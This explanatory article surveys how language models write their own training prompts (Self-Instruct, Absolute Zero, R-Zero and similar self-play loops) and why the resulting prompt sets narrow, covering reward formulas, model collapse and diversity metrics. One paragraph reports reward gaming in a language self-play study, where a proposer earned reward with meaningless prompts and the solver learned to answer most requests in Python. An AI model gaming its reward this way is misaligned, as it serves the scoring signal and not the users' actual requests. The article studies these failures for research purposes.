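# Keeping behavioral coverage when models generate their own training prompts

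## How a model writes its own training prompts

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. Developers then train it further by giving it prompts, which are questions, instructions and tasks, and scoring its answers. People used to write nearly all of these prompts, but since 2022 researchers have also had language models write them. In some methods, the model being trained writes all of its own prompts. Behavioral coverage is the extent to which a set of prompts exercises all the skills and conduct that developers want from the finished model. Self-written prompts can reduce coverage because the model may keep writing the same few kinds of task and never practice the others.

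Developers have models write training prompts mainly because suitable prompts are scarce. Much current training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem, an automatic check marks the attempt right or wrong, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This requires problems with checkable answers. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) points out that writing such problems by hand is expensive and that the results cover only narrow fields. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that building large, high-quality collections may soon become unsustainable, and that a system that has surpassed people may learn little from tasks they design.

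Problems also become less useful as training continues, because under the usual method a model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or always fails. In *Golden Goose*, Lu and colleagues examined a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that had already been trained this way for more than 20,000 GPU-hours. Only about 25% of its 136,000 training examples still produced a mixture of successes and failures. A stronger model with 4 billion parameters stopped improving after about 300 training steps, while the same recipe had kept a 1.5-billion-parameter model improving for over 2,000.

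*MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems from public collections and had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, attempt each one eight times. The model had mixed results on just 12.2% of the problems. It failed every attempt on 6.3% and succeeded on every attempt on the rest. Which group a problem falls into depends on the model and the test conditions. On a subset without most of the easy problems, quadrupling the maximum answer length cut the share that the model always failed from 33.1% to 10.6%.

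### Generating prompts once and filtering them

The simplest remedy is to have a model write a large set of prompts in advance. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) developed the best-known early version, *Self-Instruct*. They started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. At each step, a program drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model, and showed them to OpenAI's GPT-3 as examples. GPT-3 then wrote new instructions, each with an input and a correct output. A filter accepted a new instruction only if its word overlap with every instruction already in the pool, measured by ROUGE-L, was below 0.7. Accepted instructions joined the pool and could serve as examples in later steps.

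This produced 52,445 instructions. When one of the researchers checked a sample of 200, 92% described a valid task, but only 54% had an instruction, input and output that were all valid. Training GPT-3 on the generated data still raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with private user data and human annotations.

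Seeds strongly influence the prompts a model generates. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, generated 1,000 prompts under each of several conditions and estimated how many distinct kinds of prompt each set contained. The most varied set generated without seeds came from DeepSeek-V4 and scored 12.0, while the Self-Instruct seed tasks themselves scored 20.0. A method that drew on the whole seed pool reached 29.1, but methods that expanded on a few examples at a time stayed near the pool's own score. The experiment measured only the variety of the prompts, not what a model learns from them.

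A set of prompts that a model writes in advance has another weakness, which seeds cannot fix. The prompts don't get harder as the model in training improves, so they become less useful for training, just as human-written prompts do.

### Training a proposer and a solver in turn

The alternative is to keep writing prompts during training and fit them to the model's current ability. One role, the proposer, writes tasks, and another, the solver, attempts them. The solver's results provide the training signal for both. Researchers call this self-play, a term also used for game programs such as AlphaZero, which mastered Go by playing against itself. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao et al., 2025) and *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025), which followed a few months later, set the pattern for language models.

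Each round begins with a model proposing tasks. In Absolute Zero, the same model also solves them. It proposes tasks by writing short Python programs with inputs to run them on. Its instructions include several of its own past tasks and a request for something different. The process can start from a single program that returns its input. R-Zero uses two separate copies of one base model, one to propose problems and one to solve them. The proposer always gets the same instruction, which is to invent a new, difficult competition problem from any field of mathematics.

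Absolute Zero then verifies each proposed program by running it and recording the output. It discards the task if the program fails, uses certain risky software packages, or gives different results on two runs. Each remaining task has a program, an input and an output, and the solver must supply the missing part by predicting the output, finding an input that leads to the output, or writing a program that fits a set of examples. Python can check all of these answers. R-Zero, which has no such checker, has its solver answer each question ten times and treats the most common answer as correct.

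A majority can be wrong. Huang and colleagues compared the majority answers with those of GPT-4o, a stronger outside model, on 200 questions from the first round. The two matched on 79% of the questions. Agreement fell in later rounds, and the solver's own scores eventually fell too.

The solver then makes its attempts, and both roles receive rewards. R-Zero first trains the proposer for a few steps against a fixed solver. The improved proposer then writes 8,000 candidate questions, and the system keeps those where three to seven of the solver's ten answers match the majority answer. The solver trains on these questions, with a reward of one for each answer that matches the majority and zero otherwise. Absolute Zero instead updates its single model on both roles at every step.

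Finally, the round repeats with the updated models. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which applies the loop to models that search for information, describes the intended effect. As the solver improves, the proposer receives less reward for simple questions, which encourages it to generate harder ones.

The model learns by comparing its attempts at the same prompt. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that R-Zero uses, the model produces a group of answers to one prompt and each answer gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and answers with a negative result less likely. Suppose right answers get a reward of 1, wrong answers get 0, and two of eight answers are right. The average is 0.25, so before the division a right answer scores +0.75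 and a wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every answer scores zero and the prompt has no effect on the model.

This is why designers of these systems care so much about solve rates. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G attempts contains both right and wrong answers as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the solve rate. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calculates that with eight attempts, this chance is 0.992 at a solve rate of 0.5 and 0.337 at 0.95. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) defines a simpler related measure, learnability, as p(1 − p). It is zero when the solver always or never succeeds and peaks at 0.25 when it succeeds half the time.

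### How the proposer earns its reward

R-Zero's reward for a proposed question has two parts. The first measures the solver's uncertainty as 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the solver's ten answers that agree with the most common one. This term equals one when p is exactly ½ and falls linearly on either side. R-Zero uses p as a proxy for the true solve rate, which is unknown.

The second part is a penalty for repetition. The program compares every pair of questions in a batch with BLEU, a score of shared word sequences, and takes one minus that score as their distance. It then gathers the questions into clusters with a distance threshold of 0.5. A question loses an amount equal to its cluster's share of the batch. The penalty has an adjustable weight, which Huang and colleagues set to 1, and *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reuses the penalty with the same weight. Altogether:

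reward = max(0, 1 − 2|p − ½| − cluster size ÷ batch size)

If six of ten answers to a question agree, p is 0.6 and the uncertainty term is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If the question's cluster holds a quarter of the batch, the penalty is 0.25 and the reward is 0.55. In a batch of 128, the same question without any near-copies would earn about 0.79. If nine of the ten answers agreed, the uncertainty term would be only 0.2, which is less than the 0.25 penalty, so the reward would be zero.

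The penalty depends on how many questions in the current batch have similar wording. Two questions that call for the same method in different words can therefore fall into different clusters and receive almost no penalty.

Absolute Zero has no such penalty. Its proposer's reward is one minus the solve rate, or zero if the solver always or never succeeds. Learnability and the chance of a mixed group are each the same at solve rates of 0.1 and 0.9, but Absolute Zero's reward is nine times as large for the harder task.

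| Solve rate | Learnability | Chance of a mixed group of eight | Absolute Zero's reward | R-Zero's uncertainty term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues justify their peak at one half with a theoretical result. The gap between the current solver and an optimal one is at least p(1 − p) divided by a constant, and this lower bound is largest at one half. The result does not establish that questions at one half teach fastest. Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) give some reason for doubt in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*. When they put a reward with the R-Zero shape into Absolute Zero, final validation accuracy fell by 2%. They tested one system, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the result is stronger evidence against a universal rule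 than against R-Zero itself.

It is also unclear how much the proposer's training contributes. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver role, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model dropped from 46.8 to 45.4. Hiding past tasks from the proposer had a larger effect, lowering the mathematics score by about 5 points, and they suggest that the examples may have helped by making the tasks more diverse. In R-Zero, training the proposer helped the smaller of two models from the same family more. After one round, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 3.7 points higher on mathematics benchmarks with a trained proposer than with an untrained one, while an 8-billion-parameter model scored 1.5 points higher.

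The loop has since spread to other kinds of work, with changes mostly in how it checks answers. *Tool-R0* (2026) uses it to train models that call external software tools, and removes duplicate tasks before they reach the solver. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies the loop to everyday instructions, which have no exact answer. A separate model scores the solver's responses, and the proposer's reward is higher when those scores are low.

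Meaningless prompts can also get that reward, since they too lead to low scores. In some runs the exchange degenerated into nonsense, and with one scoring model the solver learned to answer most requests in Python whether or not that helped. Kuba and colleagues added a score for the quality of the prompt and response together, which kept training stable. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 40.6% against its starting version, about the same as the 40.9% for a model trained on an existing set of instructions.

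### Coverage, diversity and novelty

These rewards favor tasks of a certain difficulty and, in R-Zero's case, tasks that are worded differently from their neighbors. None of them specifies what the finished model should be able to do. Seeing what the rewards leave out requires distinguishing three properties that people often confuse.

Diversity is how much prompts differ from one another, so a set of 1,000 algebra problems on many topics, with no two alike, has high diversity. The set may cover nearly everything for a model that will only do algebra, but it has a gap for a model that should handle all of school mathematics, because it contains no geometry. Measuring coverage therefore requires specifying the task space, the whole range of tasks the model should handle. Measuring diversity doesn't require this, which makes diversity easier to measure and also easier to mistake for coverage.

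A prompt is novel if it differs from earlier prompts. If the proposer produced the same 1,000 problems again in the next round, that batch would be as diverse as the first but would have no novelty. The first geometry problem would be novel and would extend coverage of school mathematics, while a puzzle about chess openings would be novel without extending that coverage. Each property has its own formulas, and a method can raise one while another stays the same or falls.

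For behavioral coverage, two prompts should count as different when they call for different behavior. A problem about when two trains will meet shares few words with one about when two taps will fill a tank, but both may be solved by adding two rates and dividing, in which case a model that practices on both repeats the same exercise. A small change in wording can also call for quite different behavior. If a question omits a fact that the answer depends on, the model should ask for it or say that it is missing instead of calculating an answer.

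*MagicBeanStalk* (Lu et al.) tested how much this matters for mathematics. The researchers gave a strong model a set of problems with their solutions and asked it for variations. Many were shallow rewrites that used familiar techniques in a slightly altered setting. The paper's own method breaks a problem into easier parts, writes new versions of those parts and combines them into a new problem that requires the same chain of reasoning. In a controlled comparison, training on the original problems led to an average score of 65.3, compared with 63.9 for the direct variations and 69.2 for the newly built problems. The system had already filtered both generated sets for suitable difficulty, so the direct variations did not score lower simply because they were too easy or too hard.

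Gaps in coverage matter because the model gets no direct training signal on the missing topics. If no prompt touches geometry, the model's behavior on geometry depends on its earlier training and on what carries over from the problems it did practice. Developers call this carryover generalization, and it can work well. Absolute Zero trained two 7-billion-parameter models only on code tasks, yet they gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics benchmarks. Models from other projects that had trained on human-selected code problems gained an average of 0.65 points. R-Zero's mathematics questions also raised a 4-billion-parameter model's general reasoning scores by 7.5 points.

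In *Golden Goose*, Lu and colleagues took a model that had stopped improving and continued to train it on its original data, which contained little science. Its science and engineering scores rose by only 0.13 points. When they added 0.7 million new tasks, many of them from science textbooks, the scores rose by 3.48 points. Some of this gain may have come from the tasks being new to the model rather than from filling the gap in science. But the gain was larger in science than in mathematics and code, which the original data covered better.

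All of these benchmarks pose questions with a definite right answer. Yu and colleagues surveyed self-play research and found that studies also cluster in fields where a program can check the result. Gains in algebra and code are weak evidence that a model will admit ignorance, ask for missing information or decline a harmful request if no training prompt has called for these behaviors.

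## Why a self-generated prompt set narrows

A proposer can leave such gaps even if nobody intends them, for three main reasons. First, the model that plays the proposer usually favors typical outputs before self-play begins. Second, each round contains a limited number of prompts, so rare kinds of task can drop out by chance. Third, training makes high-reward tasks more common at the expense of all others. Most of the research on these causes concerns models that answer prompts or learn from earlier models' text, so applying it to proposers requires some caution.

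### The starting model favors typical outputs

A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and a program draws the output from those probabilities. A base model, which has been trained only to predict text, produces widely varied outputs because its training text is varied. Post-training, the further training that developers give the model, usually narrows this range.

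*BARE* (2025) measured the difference in a setting close to prompt writing. The base and instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B each wrote 500 example newsgroup posts. The base version covered 19 of the 20 topic categories, and the instruction-trained version covered 14. In one other domain, however, the base version repeated phrases from the examples in its prompt, and its output was less diverse than the instruction-trained version's.

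Human preferences may partly explain the narrowing. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier research in which people comparing answers tended to prefer the ones a base model was more likely to produce, even when the alternatives were equally correct. Training on such preferences pushes a model toward conventional answers, and collecting more of them does not remove the bias. But in the paper's own experiments, some models started out more varied than the data they were meant to imitate. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) could bring a model's diversity closer to that of the data, whether it started too low or too high.

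Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of diversity stage by stage in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 kinds of task, including mathematics, code, summaries and stories. Each model answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers turned the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and calculated the average distance between them.

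The versions belong to three lineages:

- Think learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions that two other models had written. It then went through preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning.
- Instruct went through the same three stages with different data. It started from the first Think version and learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider mix of sources.
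- RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The table gives the average change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | Learning from examples | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
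| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came before reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep early drop to its two sources, whose solutions resembled one another. The broader Instruct data restored a median of 40% of what Think had lost, but preference optimization then removed much of that gain. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct began from a model that had already narrowed.

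Reinforcement learning raised diversity in the Think lineage, mainly on code and summaries. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had so little diversity left that further training could only increase it. In Instruct, reinforcement learning reduced diversity. On a set of grade-school math problems, this stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity. RL-Zero preserved far more diversity but was much less reliable. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of those problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

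Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers only. Less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on one set of coding problems, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. A proposer likewise loses nothing useful when it stops writing broken problems, but it may also stop writing some valid kinds.

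In story writing, the answers became more alike in meaning even though their wording became more varied. From the base model to Think, a score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between answers fell from 0.54 to 0.20. If proposers behave similarly, R-Zero's penalty on shared wording would miss much of the narrowing.

These experiments measured answers to prompts that people had written. A model that writes a task is also answering a prompt, and R-Zero's proposer gets the same instruction every time. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests that a fixed instruction reduces variety. Four models answered five open-ended questions, such as naming an occupation, 200 times under each condition. Drawing from ten rewordings of the question raised the entropy of the answers, a measure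 of how evenly they spread over the possibilities, by about 1.0 on average, while changing only spaces and punctuation raised it by 0.02. The gain varied between models, and one model whose answers were already varied gave less varied answers when one of the questions was reworded.

### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

The best-known study of repeated answers is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and selected 100 for close study. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail. Each model answered each of the 100 requests 50 times, with settings that allow considerable randomness. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of answers. This value is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the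 texts are unrelated.

In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with only 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to different requests. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. This suggests that using several models as proposers might add little variety to the prompts. However, in the experiment by Yu and colleagues on model-written prompts, models working without seeds wrote markedly different sets of prompts from one another.

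Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original comparison exaggerates the effect. Two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format, so they will be more similar than answers to unrelated requests even if their ideas differ. Using answers from 43 of the original models, the researchers measured the similarity of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and the other to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas.

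A smaller effect remained after this correction. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same prompt, but that does not explain all of it.

The reanalysis also found that one metaphor for time dominates the answers, whereas Jiang and colleagues had reported two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues had a language model label the original answers, and rivers appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in just 3.3%. The rest formed a long tail of rare comparisons. Models can therefore produce unusual ideas under an ordinary prompt, even if they seldom do.

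Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers need to change how they train models, because a sampling method meant to increase variety left most answers similar. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about other ways of using a model. They tested five rewordings of the metaphor request on 15 models and 12 topics. The most effective rewording, which described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, raised the average effective number of dimensions spanned by a single model's embeddings from 17.4 to 28.9.

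The strongest rewordings also reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labeling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas did not increase significantly (it went from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt), and more answers became impossible to classify. The researchers did not establish whether the answers remained as good. Prompting can therefore spread out a model's outputs, but there is little evidence that it adds new kinds of output.

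Neither study measured how similar people's answers are. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares people's answers with those of 23 open models on 390 prompts in 13 languages. Repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people. But this compares one model with several people, and there were only about three human answers per prompt. It is fairer to compare different models with different people. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, and they were more alike than people's answers in every language except Basque. The pooled gap of 0.093 between models and people is good evidence that models narrow the range of answers, but by less than the repeated-sampling figures imply.

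### Small samples lose rare kinds of task

Even a proposer with no preference for typical tasks would lose some kinds of task by chance. If it writes a certain kind with probability q, the chance that M independent prompts include none of that kind is (1 − q)^M. For example, a kind with probability 0.001 would appear once on average in 1,000 prompts, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

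| Probability of the kind | Chance it is missing from 1,000 prompts | Chance it is missing from 8,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | almost zero |
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 0.0001 | 90% | 45% |

The second sample size is the number of candidate questions that R-Zero generates in a round. A sample that large very likely includes a kind of question with probability 0.001, but it misses a kind ten times rarer almost half the time.

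If the next model learns only from the sample and copies its frequencies exactly, a missing kind is lost permanently because the new model gives it a probability of zero. A kind that appears once in 1,000 prompts has a probability of 0.001 again, so it faces the same 37% risk in the next round. Starting from 0.001, the chance that a kind has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds, 73% after five and 84% after ten. Its average frequency over many runs doesn't fall, because it becomes more common in some runs while it disappears from others.

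*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made this effect widely known. In model collapse, as the paper defines it, models trained on earlier models' output represent the original data less and less accurately. Rare cases disappear first, and in the late stage little variety remains. The paper also proves that the idealized process above always ends with a single kind. Each kind's chance of being the one that survives equals its share of the original data.

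Real models add other errors because they cannot represent the data perfectly and their training is imperfect. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each new generation on text generated by the previous one. Later generations wrote more of the text that the first model was likely to produce. They also wrote some text that it would almost never have produced, so narrowing and new errors appeared together. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

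In these experiments, generated data replaced most or all of the original. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if new data accumulates alongside the old. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Each model wrote a new set of stories as large as the first, and the researchers trained the next model from scratch. Errors on unseen original stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept all the stories. Larger sets of purely generated stories only slowed this rise, so the benefit of keeping the old stories did not come from quantity alone.

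A simple statistical model, in which each generation fits a straight line to noisy data, explains the difference. When new data replaces the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after n generations is n times the first amount. When data accumulates, generation i adds an amount proportional to 1/i², because all the earlier data dilutes its noise. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times the first amount however many generations follow.

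Rare kinds of data can disappear even when average error is limited. In the same study, a model that generated pictures of faces still lost some variety when data accumulated. Its pictures still varied in major features such as gender, but it no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. A prompt set could likewise keep its main subjects but lose unusual tasks, with little effect on an average score.

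Later work disagrees about how far accumulation helps. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, 2024) prove for their statistical model that training on generated data alone makes collapse unavoidable. They also estimate how much generated data can be mixed with real data before collapse occurs. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) recounts arguments that accumulation only delays collapse and that each generation may need fresh real data.

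Some of this disagreement is about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Two research groups looked at the same graph, in which error doubled and then leveled off. One group called this collapse because error had increased, while the other did not because error had stopped growing. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues think error is unlikely to grow without limit when real data remains in use, but they expect models to lose some rare material.

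Sampling alone is very slow to reduce a prompt set to a single kind of task. The expected time grows in proportion to the number of prompts per round. With two equally common kinds and 1,000 prompts per round, a standard formula from population genetics gives an expected time of about 1,400 rounds before one kind disappears. Self-play runs for language models are far shorter, so chance is much more likely to remove rare kinds of task than to leave only one.

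Self-play also differs from these models in making permanent loss less likely. A neural network doesn't exactly copy the frequencies in its latest sample. R-Zero's proposer continues from its existing parameters, so a kind of prompt that is missing from one round can still appear in the next, but the solver gets no practice on it until it reappears.

Generated data can also improve some skills while weakening others. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on accumulated data that included its own generated problems. On grade-school mathematics, the model improved at skills that were already strong, such as solving problems about money, but got worse at weaker ones, including algebra and scheduling. They argue that an unguided model writes too many tasks of the kinds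 it already does well. Sampling error alone would not produce this pattern, because it does not favor strong skills over weak ones.

Filters can also add bias. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) examines systems that compare generated data with a small collection of real data and discard whatever doesn't fit. If the collection lacks a rare but valid kind of example, the filter tends to remove those examples along with the bad data. A filter meant to prevent collapse can therefore speed it up, especially where real examples are scarce.

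### Reward concentrates probability

Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities deliberately. A common version maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the starting model writes task x, π(x) the new probability and R(x) the reward. The training objective is

Σ π(x)R(x) − β Σ π(x) log[π(x) ÷ π₀(x)]

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they separate. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation of the best π. The probabilities must add up to one, so the derivation introduces a constant λ for that condition. At the optimum, the derivative for each task is zero:

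R(x) − β(log[π(x) ÷ π₀(x)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(x) gives

π(x) = π₀(x) × exp(R(x) ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. A task's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(R ÷ β), so a given difference in reward between two tasks multiplies the odds between them by a fixed factor.

Suppose a proposer starts with two equally likely families of tasks, and each task earns a reward of 0.50 in the first family and 0.40 in the second. Absolute Zero's reward would give these values if the solver succeeded on 50% of attempts in the first family and 60% in the second. With β at 0.05, the odds in favor of the first family grow by a factor of exp(0.10 ÷ 0.05) = exp(2), or about 7.39. The modest difference in reward moves the split from 50–50 to 88–12, cutting the second family's share by about three-quarters.

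| β | Factor by which the odds change | Resulting split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 55 to 45 |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 73 to 27 |
| 0.05 | 7.39 | 88 to 12 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3 to 0.7 |

Equal rewards would leave the original split unchanged, including any imbalance from the starting model. Even a higher reward may not make a rare family common. If the family with a reward of 0.50 starts at 1% and the family with a reward of 0.40 starts at 99%, the same calculation with β at 0.05 raises the rare family to only about 7%. *SAGE* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of the method in reasoning tasks, where training can neglect unusual but correct solutions because the starting model rarely produces them.

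Repeated rounds strengthen the effect. If each round measures the penalty from the previous round's model and the rewards stay the same, the odds multiply by 7.39 every time. The split becomes 98 to 2 after two rounds and 99.8 to 0.2 after three.

The same thing can happen without explicit reinforcement learning. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied a loop in which people choose their favorites from a model's outputs and the next model learns from those choices. They proved that, with many options per choice, t rounds have the same effect as applying the formula once with β = 1/t. In the example above, 20 rounds would produce the 88–12 split. With no other data, the loop eventually concentrates on the outputs that have or tie for the highest reward, and keeps the original proportions among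 them. Mixing in original data at every round limits how far the model can drift.

### When the formula fails

The formula describes the exact optimum under fixed rewards, and actual training can produce a narrower or broader distribution of prompts. At the optimum, every task that the starting model could write still has some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this fact to prove that the KL penalty prevents complete collapse. But a proposer that writes a few thousand prompts will almost certainly never write a task whose probability is one in a billion.

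Limited models can also lose more variety than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a simple model that picks each symbol by looking only at the one before it. Only valid outputs earned a reward, so the formula would preserve their original proportions. The model could not represent that distribution exactly. With β at 0.02, training made 99.6% of its outputs valid but left almost no variety. On a scale from 0 to 1, the result was 0.70 away from the target distribution, although the same kind of model could have come within 0.36. Large language models are far more flexible, so the experiment shows that this failure is possible but not how often it happens.

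Some systems use no KL penalty, in which case the formula's optimum would put all the probability on the best-rewarded tasks. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward itself causes the narrowing, and that the penalty only counteracts it. Yet the Olmo experiments used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and RL-Zero still kept 93% of the base model's diversity. Training that stops long before the optimum may preserve much of the original variety.

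A stronger penalty preserves more of the starting model but also limits what training can achieve. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising the penalty weight β to 0.04 in mathematics training delayed collapse but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's method, which varies the prompt templates. A penalty also cannot restore kinds of tasks the starting model already neglected.

In self-play, the rewards change as the solver learns. If the solver practices mostly on the 88% family and its success rate there rises from 50% to 65%, Absolute Zero's reward for that family falls from 0.50 to 0.35. The other family, at 0.40, then earns the higher reward, and the split can reverse. This correction depends on the solver improving, so a family that stays difficult because its problems are confusing or needlessly complicated can keep earning a high reward.

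The reward can also favor variety directly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) works through a case where outputs earn a positive reward if they are rarer than in a chosen target distribution and a negative reward if they are more common. The same formula then moves the model exactly to the target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. Rewards of 0.50 and 0.40 would then give a split of about 56 to 44 instead of 88 to 12.

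## How coverage is measured

Both rewarding rare tasks and claiming that a prompt set has narrowed require a rule for deciding which tasks are of the same kind. The simplest rules compare words. Others compare embeddings, sort prompts into categories, or estimate what each example would teach a model. Most of these rules measure diversity rather than coverage. Measuring coverage requires a reference set or a list of categories to represent the task space.

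### Word overlap

The usual word-level measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. Self-BLEU applies the BLEU score from R-Zero's repetition penalty to a whole set. For each of N prompts, a program scores how many of the prompt's n-grams also appear in the other prompts, and then averages the results:

self-BLEU = (1 ÷ N) × Σ BLEU(prompt i, all other prompts)

A high value means the prompts repeat one another. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of prompts, so R-Zero's 8,000 candidate questions would require about 32 million.

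A cheaper measure, distinct-n, needs only one pass through the set. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, define it as

distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

For example, "Find the area of a circle of radius 3" contains 8 two-word sequences. A second request that only changes the 3 to a 5 shares 7 of them. The pair therefore has 9 different sequences out of 16, for a distinct-2 score of 0.56. A hundred versions with different numbers would score 107 ÷ 800, or 0.13. The score also tends to fall as any set grows, because common phrases recur, so comparisons should use sets of equal size.

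Word counts are good at detecting templates and copies. They miss pairs such as the earlier train and tap problems, and they give excellent scores to random words. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, deal with both weaknesses by counting only valid outputs and comparing what they do. They had models write programs for open-ended tasks, ran each program on a set of test inputs, and treated two programs as the same if all their results matched. One version of their score is

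effective diversity = number of different valid programs ÷ number of programs written

If six of ten programs run without errors and those six compute four different things, the score is 0.4. This works for programs because a computer can run them. Most prompts have no such test, so researchers usually use embeddings.

### Distances between embeddings

The simplest way to summarize a set's embeddings is the average distance between all pairs:

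mean distance = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of prompts

The calculation is fast even for large sets, because the average cosine similarity can be computed from a single sum of the embeddings. But it is hard to tell from the average distance how many kinds of prompt a set contains. In a large set with m equally frequent kinds that have nothing in common, the average distance is about 1 − 1/m. Going from two kinds to four raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, while going from 50 to 100 raises it only from 0.98 to 0.99. Friedman and Dieng identify this flattening as a major weakness of the measure.

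Mean distance can also miss extreme repetition. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) repeated 100 training examples 100 times each to make a set of 10,000. Its mean distance was 0.634, the same as for 10,000 examples drawn at random from the same source. They trained Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on each set and combined its scores on two benchmarks, with zero as the average for all the sets they tested. The model scored −1.35 with the repeated set and 1.20 with the random one.

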